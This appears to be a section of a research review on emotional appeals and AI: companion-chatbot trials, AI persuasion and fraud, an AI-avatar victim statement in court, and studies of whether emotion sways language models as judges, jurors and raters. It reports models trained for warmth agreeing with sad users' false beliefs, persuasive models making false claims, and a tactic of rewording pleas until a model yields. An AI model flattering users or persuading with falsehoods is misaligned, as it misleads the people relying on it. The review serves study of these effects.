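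Longer trials have been less encouraging. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They registered their questions in advance and paid each participant $100, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

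Over the four weeks, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started on these measures. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone having a bad month may chat more because of it.

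The random assignments are better evidence. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. So a more emotional design was associated with longer use but not with more dependence. However, the comparison of loneliness and dependence adjusts for time spent, which the voices increased, so it could leave out harm that comes from longer use.

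*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also notes that the OpenAI and MIT trial had no control group. It reports a 21-day trial with a control group that played word games instead of using a companion chatbot. The chatbot made no overall difference to people's social lives.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues had no group without a chatbot either, but its comparison of warm and cold versions tests the effect of emotional design more directly. These are the average differences between them:

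| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How helpful people found the chatbot | No detectable difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher out of 100 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher out of 100 |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | 4.9 points higher out of 100 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
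| Social health after four weeks | 0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

Warmth made people more attached to the chatbot but had no measurable effect on their health. The narrow intervals around the health estimates are good evidence against a large average effect within a month. Moderately warm versions created the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that moderate level.

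The result on consciousness weakens the sceptical argument that people discount a machine's emotions because they know it has none. After a month with a warm chatbot, but not after a single conversation, participants were less sure that AI was not conscious, though most still thought it was not.

The researchers also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that can signal dependence. They found it in 23% of participants, but this was not a diagnosis, and many would have shown the pattern with a cold chatbot too. The researchers estimate that using a warm version instead of a cold one increased the share of people showing the pattern by about four percentage points (one extra person in 23). When people also talked about emotional subjects, the increase was about nine points (one in 11).

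The topic of conversation also seems to matter. Kirk and colleagues assigned some participants to discuss emotional subjects and others to discuss British politics, and the first group ended the month in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations). In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. Both differences are small and could be due to chance. Emotional subjects made people rely more on the chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but personal topics were linked to less dependence in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

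The emotional conversations may not have harmed participants. Those who had them had about the same emotional health as people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, while those who discussed politics were doing better. This suggests to the researchers that people who talked about their feelings missed out on a benefit. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so this comparison is less reliable.

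Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship later and to tell the chatbots more about themselves. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey also had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person.

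Chatbot use is only weakly linked to lower well-being through less time spent with other people. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each one-standard-deviation drop in that time went with well-being about 0.15 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of less than 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first. Chatbots may have replaced friends, or people who had lost touch with friends may have turned to chatbots. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and their experiences may have been quite different from those of the people who did.

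### Is there proof of harm?

The farewell experiments show that emotional replies can keep adults talking, and the British trial shows that a warm chatbot makes them sadder when conversations end, a sign of stronger attachment. Neither the trials nor the year-long survey shows that these effects worsen the average user's mental health.

Longer use can still be a harm in itself when people meant to leave and do not expect to enjoy staying. If the hint about one more thing kept someone for 82 extra seconds every day, that would add up to a little over eight hours a year. This is not much for one person, and the effect would probably wear off, but across an app's millions of users, people who had tried to leave would lose a great deal of time.

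The averages are much weaker evidence about rare and serious harm. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users and note that vulnerable people may come to explicit harm even if a general population does not. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a trial with a thousand users would be expected to include only one case, and the researchers could not distinguish it from a crisis that would have happened anyway.

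The trials also leave out teenagers, the users people worry about most. The British trial included only adults, and the average participant in the OpenAI and MIT trial was about 40. In a national survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month.

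## AI-written appeals in persuasion, fraud and court

Companion apps use emotion to keep people talking. Campaigners, charities and fraudsters also want people to act, such as by voting, donating or transferring money. AI can help all of them, but it may do so mainly by supplying facts or by working faster and more cheaply than a person, rather than by stirring emotion.

### Facts or feelings?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways for AI to persuade people. In three experiments, 19 language models tried to change the minds of almost 77,000 British adults on political issues. The researchers told the models simply to persuade in some conversations. In others, they told them to give plenty of facts and evidence, tell stories, fit the argument to the listener's moral values, or draw out the listener's own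 experiences before arguing, a method that campaigners call deep canvassing.

The instruction to use facts worked best, changing opinions about 27% more than the simple instruction did. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

These results count against the idea that AI persuades mainly by stirring emotion, but they do not measure the effect of emotion alone, because a model that tells a story has less room for facts in its replies.

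Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The conversations were by text, and the researchers did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The debaters moved listeners' opinions 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a non-political chat did. The AI models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

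The models' main advantage seems to have been speed. They answered almost at once with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as a debater, though the debaters in that test had also had extra coaching. Under these limits, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of humans and AI models, those that made more claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones.

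But slowing the models down also made them seem less warm. Listeners' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of how understood they felt fell by about 7. None of these experiments tested the effect of emotion alone by having a model make the same claims with more and less feeling.

Another experiment raised real money for Save the Children, the charity in the letter about Rokia. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years. Some participants talked to a canvasser and others to Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, and they could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

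The researchers had told the model to explain what donations achieve. Facts about what a pound can buy can make a small gift seem worthwhile. Adding figures to Rokia's story reduced donations in the experiment by Small and colleagues, but those figures described how many people were hungry, which can make a small gift look pointless.

Participants said the AI aroused more emotion than the canvassers did. They also rated it higher on all six of the other qualities that the researchers thought might encourage giving, and some of those gaps were larger, including the one for helping them plan to donate. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that people who found the model convincing may have rated everything about it more highly. The canvassers may also have been at a disadvantage, because they usually meet people in person and couldn't use facial expressions or tone of voice in text messages. The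 experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI makes better emotional appeals than canvassers do in person.

Most of the influence was temporary. In September 2026 the researchers asked people from the political experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. When people from the donation experiment received another £1, about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they gave. Temporary influence is still enough for fraud, because the victim has to be persuaded only until the money has gone.

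### Adding emotion to a bad argument

*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) came closer to changing only the emotion. The researchers took 200 short arguments from teaching materials, each with one of five common fallacies, such as arguing in a circle or attacking a person instead of their argument. They then used language models to write four emotional versions of each, adding a personal story or a vivid image, or swapping in loaded words, while trying to keep the faulty reasoning the same. One circular argument became "Being sadly overweight leads to a heartbreakingly shortened lifespan because it's tragically unhealthy."

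Three people judged each of the 1,000 arguments. All the judges were native English speakers with some higher education, recruited online from Britain and the United States. For each argument, they chose which of the five fallacies, if any, it contained, named the emotion they felt most strongly and rated how convincing it was.

They noticed some fallacy in about 91% of the original arguments and 86% of the emotional ones. They were also worse at naming the right fallacy in the emotional arguments, as measured by an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when people miss a fallacy or mistake one kind for another. The score dropped from 0.56 for the original arguments to an average of about 0.48 for the emotional ones, a relative fall of 14.5%.

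Yet the emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing. Most of the arguments were so weak that they convinced hardly anyone in either form. Emotional wording may help more when an argument is already close to convincing.

People's scores also varied with the emotion they reported:

| Strongest emotion the reader felt | F1 score for identifying fallacies |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.53 |
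| Anger | 0.50 |
| Surprise | 0.46 |
| Disgust | 0.46 |
| None | 0.44 |
| Sadness | 0.34 |
| Fear | 0.28 |

Readers found arguments more convincing when they felt fear, sadness or enjoyment, and less convincing when they felt anger or disgust. Chen and colleagues suggest that fear and sadness make people reason less well, while enjoyment makes them more open to a claim even when they can see the flaws in the argument for it.

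This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not control which emotion each reader felt. Readers who missed the flaw in an argument about a danger may have felt afraid because they believed it, while those who saw the flaw may have been angry at the person making the argument. That could explain why angry readers did fairly well here, although angry mock jurors analyse information less carefully. Fear was also the emotion readers reported least often, so its score depends on relatively few judgements.

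The overall score may also have fallen for other reasons. The experiment had no versions that an AI had rewritten in neutral language, so rewriting alone may have made the fallacies harder to see. In an earlier check of eight models, the rewritten argument kept its fallacy 89% of the time. The researchers then picked models and methods that did well on this check, but some rewrites in the main experiment may still not have kept the fallacy, so some answers counted as mistakes may have been correct. Readers also reported an emotion only about half the time, so loaded words may have obscured some fallacies without making readers feel anything.

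Finally, every argument in the set was meant to be fallacious, so readers may have become less inclined to object to arguments in general, including sound ones.

### Cloned voices

In January 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, answered a call from an unknown number and heard what sounded like her fifteen-year-old daughter sobbing. A man then said he had the girl and at first demanded a $1 million ransom. DeStefano had paid nothing when she learned that her daughter was safe. She later told a US Senate subcommittee that she had never doubted the voice. She believes the callers cloned it with AI, though nobody has publicly confirmed this.

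Criminals made such calls long before they could copy a voice. In the "grandparent scam", a caller pretends to be a grandchild in jail or hospital who needs money immediately, and uses tears and a bad line to disguise the wrong voice. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, people reported more than 5,100 phone scams in 2022 by callers posing as friends or relatives, with losses of about $11 million. These figures include calls made without AI and leave out scams that victims never reported.

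Cloning makes the disguise much better. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. These listeners were calm and did not know the speakers. A mother knows her daughter's voice far better, but on a call like DeStefano's she is listening for signs that her daughter is hurt rather than for flaws in the sound.

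In these cases, a parent who has good reason to think somebody has kidnapped her daughter is right to be frightened. She is wrong about who is on the phone, and fear makes that mistake more dangerous because she may not dare to stop and check. The FTC therefore advises people to call the relative back on a number they know, which protects them even if they cannot calm down or hear anything wrong with the voice.

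### Romance fraud

A false romance develops over weeks or months, which gives the victim more time to check the story but also to become attached. In early 2025 French media reported that a woman had lost €830,000 to somebody posing as the actor Brad Pitt. The fraudster sent her AI-generated pictures of Pitt in a hospital bed and asked her to pay for his treatment. Apart from the pictures, the fraud used traditional methods, including declarations of love and excuses for why Pitt could not pay the bills himself.

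Official figures do not show how much AI has added to this kind of crime. Romance fraud losses reported to the FBI fell from $956 million in 2021 to $672 million in 2024, while chatbots became widely available. But many fraudsters now use "romance baiting", in which they win someone's affection and then recommend a fake investment, and victims may report this as investment fraud. Reported losses in that category rose from about $1.5 billion to $6.6 billion over the same period. That increase is not good evidence of AI's effect, because criminal groups also expanded by forcing thousands of trafficked people to send messages from compounds in Southeast Asia.

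Gilad Gressel and colleagues compared AI with human operators in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). They interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of romance-baiting operations and found that these operations already used language models widely. They also estimated that 87% of the work was routine conversation that AI could take over. In a week-long blind experiment, participants trusted an AI agent more than human operators. They were also more likely to do what the AI asked (46%) than what the humans asked (18%).

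The experiment was small, and agreeing to a request in a study is very different from handing over one's savings. The AI may also have won people's trust by replying more promptly and remembering more of what they had said, rather than through emotion. Some criminals do seem to value emotional skill, however. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a service for romance fraudsters, with more than 10,000 users a month, advertised the company's Claude model for its "high EQ", or emotional intelligence.

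If an AI agent only replaces a trafficked worker, its victims may lose the same amount they would have lost to the worker. AI increases the total harm to victims if it lets criminals reach more people, succeed with a larger share of them or take more from each. The experiment by Gressel and colleagues is some evidence of a higher success rate, and AI's low cost makes wider reach likely. But nobody can tell from the reported losses how large either effect is.

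### When a dead victim appears to speak

Christopher Pelkey's family openly used the same kind of technology to influence a judge. In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot Pelkey, who was 37 and unarmed, during a road rage confrontation at a traffic light in Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At his sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's relatives and friends first described their grief. Then his sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother spoke in a copy of his voice.

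The figure began by saying it was an AI recreation. It told Horcasitas that the two men could probably have been friends in another life, and that it believed in forgiveness. Wales wrote the words herself and made the video with her husband and a friend. "Our goal was to make the judge cry," she said, according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025).

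The judge, Todd Lang, was clearly moved. He told the family "I loved that AI" and called the forgiveness genuine. He noted that they had demanded the maximum sentence but had let Pelkey "speak from his heart as you saw it", and said, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, the longest term available according to Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence Because Judge Relied on AI Video* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

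The sentence was less harsh than this comparison suggests. Horcasitas also received more than two years for endangerment, but Lang let him serve both terms at the same time, while prosecutors had wanted him to serve one after the other. His lawyer said in Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* that Horcasitas would therefore spend less time in prison than prosecutors had requested.

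So it is hard to know how the video affected the sentence. A message of forgiveness gives a judge a reason to be lenient, but seeing a likeable man talk and smile may make his death feel like a greater loss, which would lead to a longer sentence. Lang had heard from many grieving people before the video began, and he might have chosen the same term without it.

On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the manslaughter conviction but threw out the sentence. The judges said they could not tell exactly how the video had affected Lang's decision, but wrote that "there is no question it played a role". Horcasitas's lawyer had argued that the lifelike figure carried "undue emotional weight", but the court objected mainly that the video was unreliable. It presented what Wales imagined her brother would say as if he were saying it, which the court said "erases the interpretive distance"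 between the family's belief and the victim's own voice. The judges did not object to real footage of Pelkey that the family had included.

In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, Gault (2026) reports that Wales is ready to read the same script aloud at a new hearing and understands this to be lawful. If she is right, only the speaker has to change, and the emotional content can stay.

That change matters because a relative giving an ordinary victim impact statement can describe their own grief from experience, but nobody can observe whether a dead man forgives the person who killed him. Prosecutors argued that Wales knew her brother well and that the script fitted something he had written, and these are fair reasons to take her opinion seriously. But the sincere expression of the figure on the screen adds no evidence of what Pelkey felt, because it would have looked the same if he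 had been a man who never forgave anyone.

Relatives could also use such a figure to get around limits on what they may say. Part of *Booth* still bars them from giving their opinions about the sentence in death penalty cases, but they could try writing a script in which the victim asks for an execution. In Pelkey's case, the defence may not have known that the video was coming. Lawyers for his family said Arizona does not require victims to disclose their statements in advance, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*.

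The court held that disclosing that the figure was artificial did not solve the problem, writing that "no disclaimer could cure that error." Lang's remarks give this some support, since he knew he was watching an AI and still talked about what he had heard Pelkey say. This fits the worry that people respond to a machine's emotional display even when they know what it is. However, "as you saw it" suggests that Lang also remembered who had written the script. Wales told Gault that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, but the passage the appeal court quoted refers to it several times.

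By late October 2026, prosecutors were appealing to the Arizona Supreme Court, according to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026). If they lose, Lang is due to sentence Horcasitas again. He would hear the same words, this time from Wales herself rather than from the video. Comparing the two sentencings would be close to a natural experiment on the video's effect if Lang had not already seen it.

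## Do emotional appeals change what AI models decide?

If an AI model had sentenced Horcasitas in Judge Lang's place, it might have applied the sentencing law and ignored the video's message of forgiveness. It might also have responded much as Lang did, because language models learn from human writing, and people often write about being moved. Researchers have found both kinds of response, and which one they get seems to depend heavily on what they ask the model to do.

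### AI models as judges

The best-known evidence that models resist sympathy comes from Posner and Saran, who gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal in which sympathy had apparently swayed federal judges. GPT-4o followed precedent, and portraying the defendant more sympathetically in the case materials made no detectable difference. The researchers then reworded their instructions in several ways to make the model decide more like a human judge, with little success, so the result does not seem to depend on one particular wording.

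That experiment used a single case and a single model. A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested newer models on the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. The court had to decide whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska applied. Some American states follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others use a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The judges made errors even under the rule, and Klerman and Spamann found that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the rule instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law "without fail", according to a passage from the paper that a reader quoted on the forum Hacker News.

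The models did the legal work very well, but this is weak evidence about emotion. If a model always gives the correct answer, sympathy has not changed its answers. But sympathy for one party over the other had no detectable effect on the judges either, so the case can't show that models resist an appeal that sways judges. The judges did lean somewhat towards the plaintiff, however appealing that person was, and the models did not. Perhaps the judges felt for anyone hurt in an accident. But which state's law applies is a technical question, and few people have strong feelings about it.

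Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested models on a wider range of cases. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. In these cases, applying a legal rule was in tension with doing justice in the particular circumstances. People balanced the two. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just.

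So the models seem to treat the instructions as a choice between two tasks and do only the one they are given, rather than favouring legal rules as such. A human judge told to "follow the law", by contrast, still notices when the result is cruel. The models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir told them to consider sympathy for the litigant, or asked them to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but they remained far more rigid than people.

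In the lecture summarised by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner attributed this rigidity to models learning the "official story" of the law from the formal reasoning in judges' opinions, which can differ from how judges really decide. This fits the war crimes experiment, in which none of the judges mentioned the defendant's characteristics in their written reasons. A model trained on thousands of such opinions would encounter many precedents but little expression of sympathy. The explanation is plausible, but researchers would have to test it by training models on different kinds of legal writing and comparing their decisions.

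### Is ignoring sympathy an advantage?

Posner and Saran leave open whether a model that follows the law more closely than judges do is a better judge. A Washington Post commentary on their experiment, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the result could reveal either the fallibility of human judges or their "superior wisdom".

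*Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error but warns that this can be misleading. If the law is a loose standard, a judge who reaches an unexpected result may be using discretion that the standard allows, and that discretion could be valuable. A model that applied an eviction deadline equally to the nurse and the rude tenant would do what supporters of dispassionate judgement want. But the same model might have approved New York's welfare procedure in *Goldberg v. Kelly* without accounting for the hardship it caused.

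Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. Consistency is usually good because litigants with the same case should get the same result. But when judges split over a difficult question, higher courts can see that it needs attention. They lose that signal if a model gives the same answer every time, and if the answer is wrong, the error is repeated in every case.

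### Moral ratings

Models seem easier to sway when there is no legal rule to apply. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, used 4,678 situations involving contested norms from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. An AI model then wrote two new versions of each situation, adding a different emotion to each without explaining it. For example, somebody who bought a purebred puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter did so "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated the original and both new versions from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

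The researchers also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of two reasonable claims and two unreasonable ones. For example, a woman might say she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, which is reasonable, or because she cheated on him, which is not. The researchers added the same emotion to all four claims in a group, so the emotion gave the models no reason to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones. The last two columns of the table show how often the models did so.

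| Model | Change in rating, positive emotion | Change in rating, negative emotion | Order reversed, positive emotion | Order reversed, negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
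| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |

The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns during training. The most striking results, such as the rise of 1.21 points and the reversals in 20% of groups, come from the two smallest models. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash changed their ratings only slightly on average, but GPT-5.1's changes had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so its individual ratings often moved up or down.

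These changes in ratings may not have been mistakes. Some of the new sentences began with "Out of" and the emotion, which gives the person's motive. Cutting a teenage daughter off from the internet out of compassion is a different act from doing it out of anger, and most people would judge it differently. The effects of particular emotions also suggest that the models treated them as information about the person. Remorse raised an action's acceptability rating even though it is a negative emotion, and relief could lower the rating, perhaps because relief suggests that the person expected to get into trouble.

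The reversals are better evidence that emotion distorted the models' judgement, because the emotion had no bearing on which claim was more reasonable. But ratings can vary from one attempt to the next, so two close ratings might swap places even without any emotion. Reversals in 3% or 4% of groups may therefore mean very little, while 20% is harder to dismiss.

Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the systematic shifts they found in models. Their comparison is much too small to show that people are harder to sway than models, particularly given how often emotion has influenced people in larger experiments. Only four people took part, and they rated 100 of the situations. Their average rating rose from 3.82 to 4.02 with a positive emotion and to 4.07 with a negative one, changes about as large as GPT-5.1's. With negative emotions, one person's average rose by 0.85 points while another's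 fell by 0.26. Each person rated all three versions of every situation, so they may have noticed what was changing and tried to be consistent.

### Victims and sad users

Models may also rate someone's character more highly just because something bad has happened to them. Psychologists have found the same tendency in people and call it the *virtuous victim effect*. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models a story about Lucia, a student who let a classmate use her iPad. In one version, the classmate broke it. The models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point scales, and their average ratings were 0.5 to 1.9 points higher when the iPad was broken. In an earlier experiment with people, the difference was about 0.5 points.

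Lucia behaved identically in both versions, so the models had no good reason to rate her differently. However, each average comes from only about ten answers, and the people in the earlier experiment had read a different story. Liu also tested a story about a sexual assault, but two of the models gave the woman the maximum score of 9 even when nothing happened to her, so their ratings could not rise. Some models refused to rate the victim. Liu did not ask the models to judge the classmate or to weigh a victim's testimony, so the results do not show that sympathy would change a verdict. A model that overrates a victim's character might still believe her testimony too readily.

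Chatbots also often have to deal with emotion from the user, whose approval developers have trained them to win. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five models to reply more warmly, then asked them questions with known answers, including medical questions. On average, the warm versions gave wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than the originals, and about 12 points more often when the user expressed sadness. The warm versions were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad.

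The researchers used the same method to train some of the models to be cold, and these did not become less accurate in the same way. This suggests that the warmth, rather than the extra training, caused the loss of accuracy. Nobody had taught the warm models to give false answers, but they may have learned from human examples that a kind reply to a sad person often avoids contradicting them.

These results help interpret those of Shin and colleagues, who found that most models they tested endorsed rash decisions more strongly when the user was distressed. A critic could say those models were only being tactful, since there is no established correct answer to whether somebody should quit a job, but a wrong answer to a medical question is much harder to defend as tact.

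### Simulated jurors

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested how AI models respond to defendants' pleas for mercy, using JuryBench, a set of 500 invented criminal cases with debatable verdicts. Each case had two alternative defendants and twelve imaginary jurors, whose politics ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Twenty models played the jurors, both with and without a statement from the defendant, and made 432,000 decisions in total. In one case, a woman had killed her partner with a single stab wound during a fight. In her statement, she said that he had come at her with a bottle, and that she had been terrified and was sorry beyond words.

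Wu scored each verdict from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious crime. When the defendant made a statement, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. But statements made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave a milder verdict 8% of the time and a more severe one 14%. The largest average changes were 0.59 points towards severity, for Qwen3, and 0.55 points towards leniency, for Gemini 3 Flash. Several of the 15 harsher models hardly changed, including GPT-5.4, which became only 0.06 points more severe.

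Wu suggests that jurors can find intense emotion suspicious and can take remorse as a confession. But the statements contained facts as well as feelings. The woman's statement gave jurors a reason to acquit her, since her partner had come at her with a bottle, but it also came close to admitting that she had stabbed him. In a bribery case, a juror played by Claude Haiku 4.5 acquitted the defendant when there was no statement but convicted him after reading one, citing "his own admission". A confession is evidence, so the emotion may have had nothing to do with the change in verdict.

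Another of Wu's results makes this explanation more likely. A lawyer rated how emotionally powerful each statement was, and in a modest majority of models, more powerful statements went with milder verdicts. If statements backfired mainly because of their emotion, the most emotional ones should usually have done the most damage. Admissions may have hurt the defendants while emotion helped them a little. But Wu did not vary the emotion while keeping the facts the same, so the more moving statements may also have described better defences.

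Remorse made a sizeable minority of the models more lenient, including DeepSeek's, but had no clear effect on half of them. With Grok and a few GPT models, it counted against the defendant. A match between the juror's politics and the defendant's background mattered more than remorse or emotional power. For instance, liberal jurors tended to be kinder to defendants whose background was likely to appeal to liberals. But the models were playing characters and may have been acting out stereotypes of how such people vote. A model might not do the same if a court asked for its own opinion.

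The cases were also artificial in other ways. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, the statements and the descriptions of the jurors, though a practising lawyer reviewed the cases and statements. The jurors never discussed the cases, and they read the statements instead of watching somebody cry. These limits matter because, according to Wu, some lawyers have begun rehearsing trials with AI jurors and rewriting statements to move real ones. These lawyers could learn that an admission is dangerous, which most lawyers already know, but learn little about how a real jury will react to the defendant's tears.

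### Emotional prompts and accuracy

Most models answer questions with a right answer about equally well whatever emotion the user expresses. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 by putting a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise in front of questions from six standard tests, including school mathematics, medical exams and everyday social situations. Accuracy hardly changed in most cases, especially in mathematics and medicine, though the effects varied more in tests of social reasoning.

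Stronger wording made only a modest difference in an experiment that compared "I am sad" with "I am very sad" and "I am extremely sad", and did the same for the other emotions. The researchers also had graduate students write emotional sentences, to check whether the AI-written ones had been unusually weak. The students' sentences produced the same pattern of results.

Earlier research had suggested a much larger effect. In 2023, Cheng Li and colleagues reported that models did better on various tasks when the prompt included a line such as "This is very important to my career". Saim and Jiang cite improvements of 8% to 115% from that work. Li and colleagues used different models from Zhao and colleagues and did not test quite the same thing. Their lines encouraged the model to try hard, while the sentences Zhao and colleagues used mostly expressed how the user felt. A user today has little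 reason to expect that sounding upset will generally make a chatbot better or worse at arithmetic.

These tests are weaker evidence about emotional appeals than they seem. Saying "I am afraid" before a mathematics problem doesn't push the model toward any particular answer. A sad user who also states a false belief does, and the warm models often agreed with the belief.

The small averages can also hide effects that cancel out. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose which of the six emotions to put before each question, based on which ones had led to correct answers on practice questions. This produced more reliable improvements than using one fixed emotion or none. Somebody who wanted a particular answer, rather than a correct one, could try something similar and keep rewording a plea until it worked. If a publicly available model were judging a court case, for example, a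 lawyer could rehearse a speech on it a hundred times beforehand, which isn't possible with a human judge.

### Why the results differ

Researchers have tested the effect of instructions most directly. Katz and Zamir changed the models' instructions but kept the cases the same, and the models switched from ignoring justice to ignoring the law. A developer or a court could therefore change how much weight a model gives to a litigant's hardship by rewriting its instructions. But Posner and Saran could not get GPT-4o to decide like a human judge by changing its instructions.

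Training also matters, at least for factual questions. Ibrahim and colleagues compared models trained to be warm with the original versions of the same models, so differences in the instructions or questions cannot explain why the warm versions made more errors. None of these studies, however, gave a warm model a legal case to test whether it is more easily swayed by sympathy.

The evidence on model size is less clear. In Saim and Jiang's study, Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims in almost a fifth of groups, while its 30-billion-parameter model did so in 3% or 4%. The larger Llama model also did better than the smaller one. But models of different sizes also differ in other ways. In JuryBench, GPT-5.4 changed its verdicts less often (17%) than GPT-5.4 Mini (22%) or GPT-5.4 Nano (25%), but the model that changed them least often was GPT-4o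 Mini, which is small and old. A juror may also be right to change a verdict after hearing new facts, so these rates are a poor measure of susceptibility to emotional appeals.

The type of task could explain much of the remaining difference. Courts usually decide yes-or-no questions under a rule, while the moral ratings had no rule and allowed seven answers. A slight influence can change a rating by a point, but it changes a verdict only if the case was already close. For example, positive emotions raised Qwen-3-30B's ratings of what people deserve by 0.79 points on average, but the reasonable claims still ranked ahead in 97% of groups. So a model could be equally sensitive to emotion in both kinds of task but look much more resistant when giving a verdict.

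Whose emotion it is may also matter. A sympathetic defendant in a court file did not sway models, but they did worse when the user was sad. Training on users' approval could explain this if it teaches models to please users and nobody else. But the studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess. Researchers could test it by giving a model the same plea twice, once as a message from the user and once as a document in the court file.

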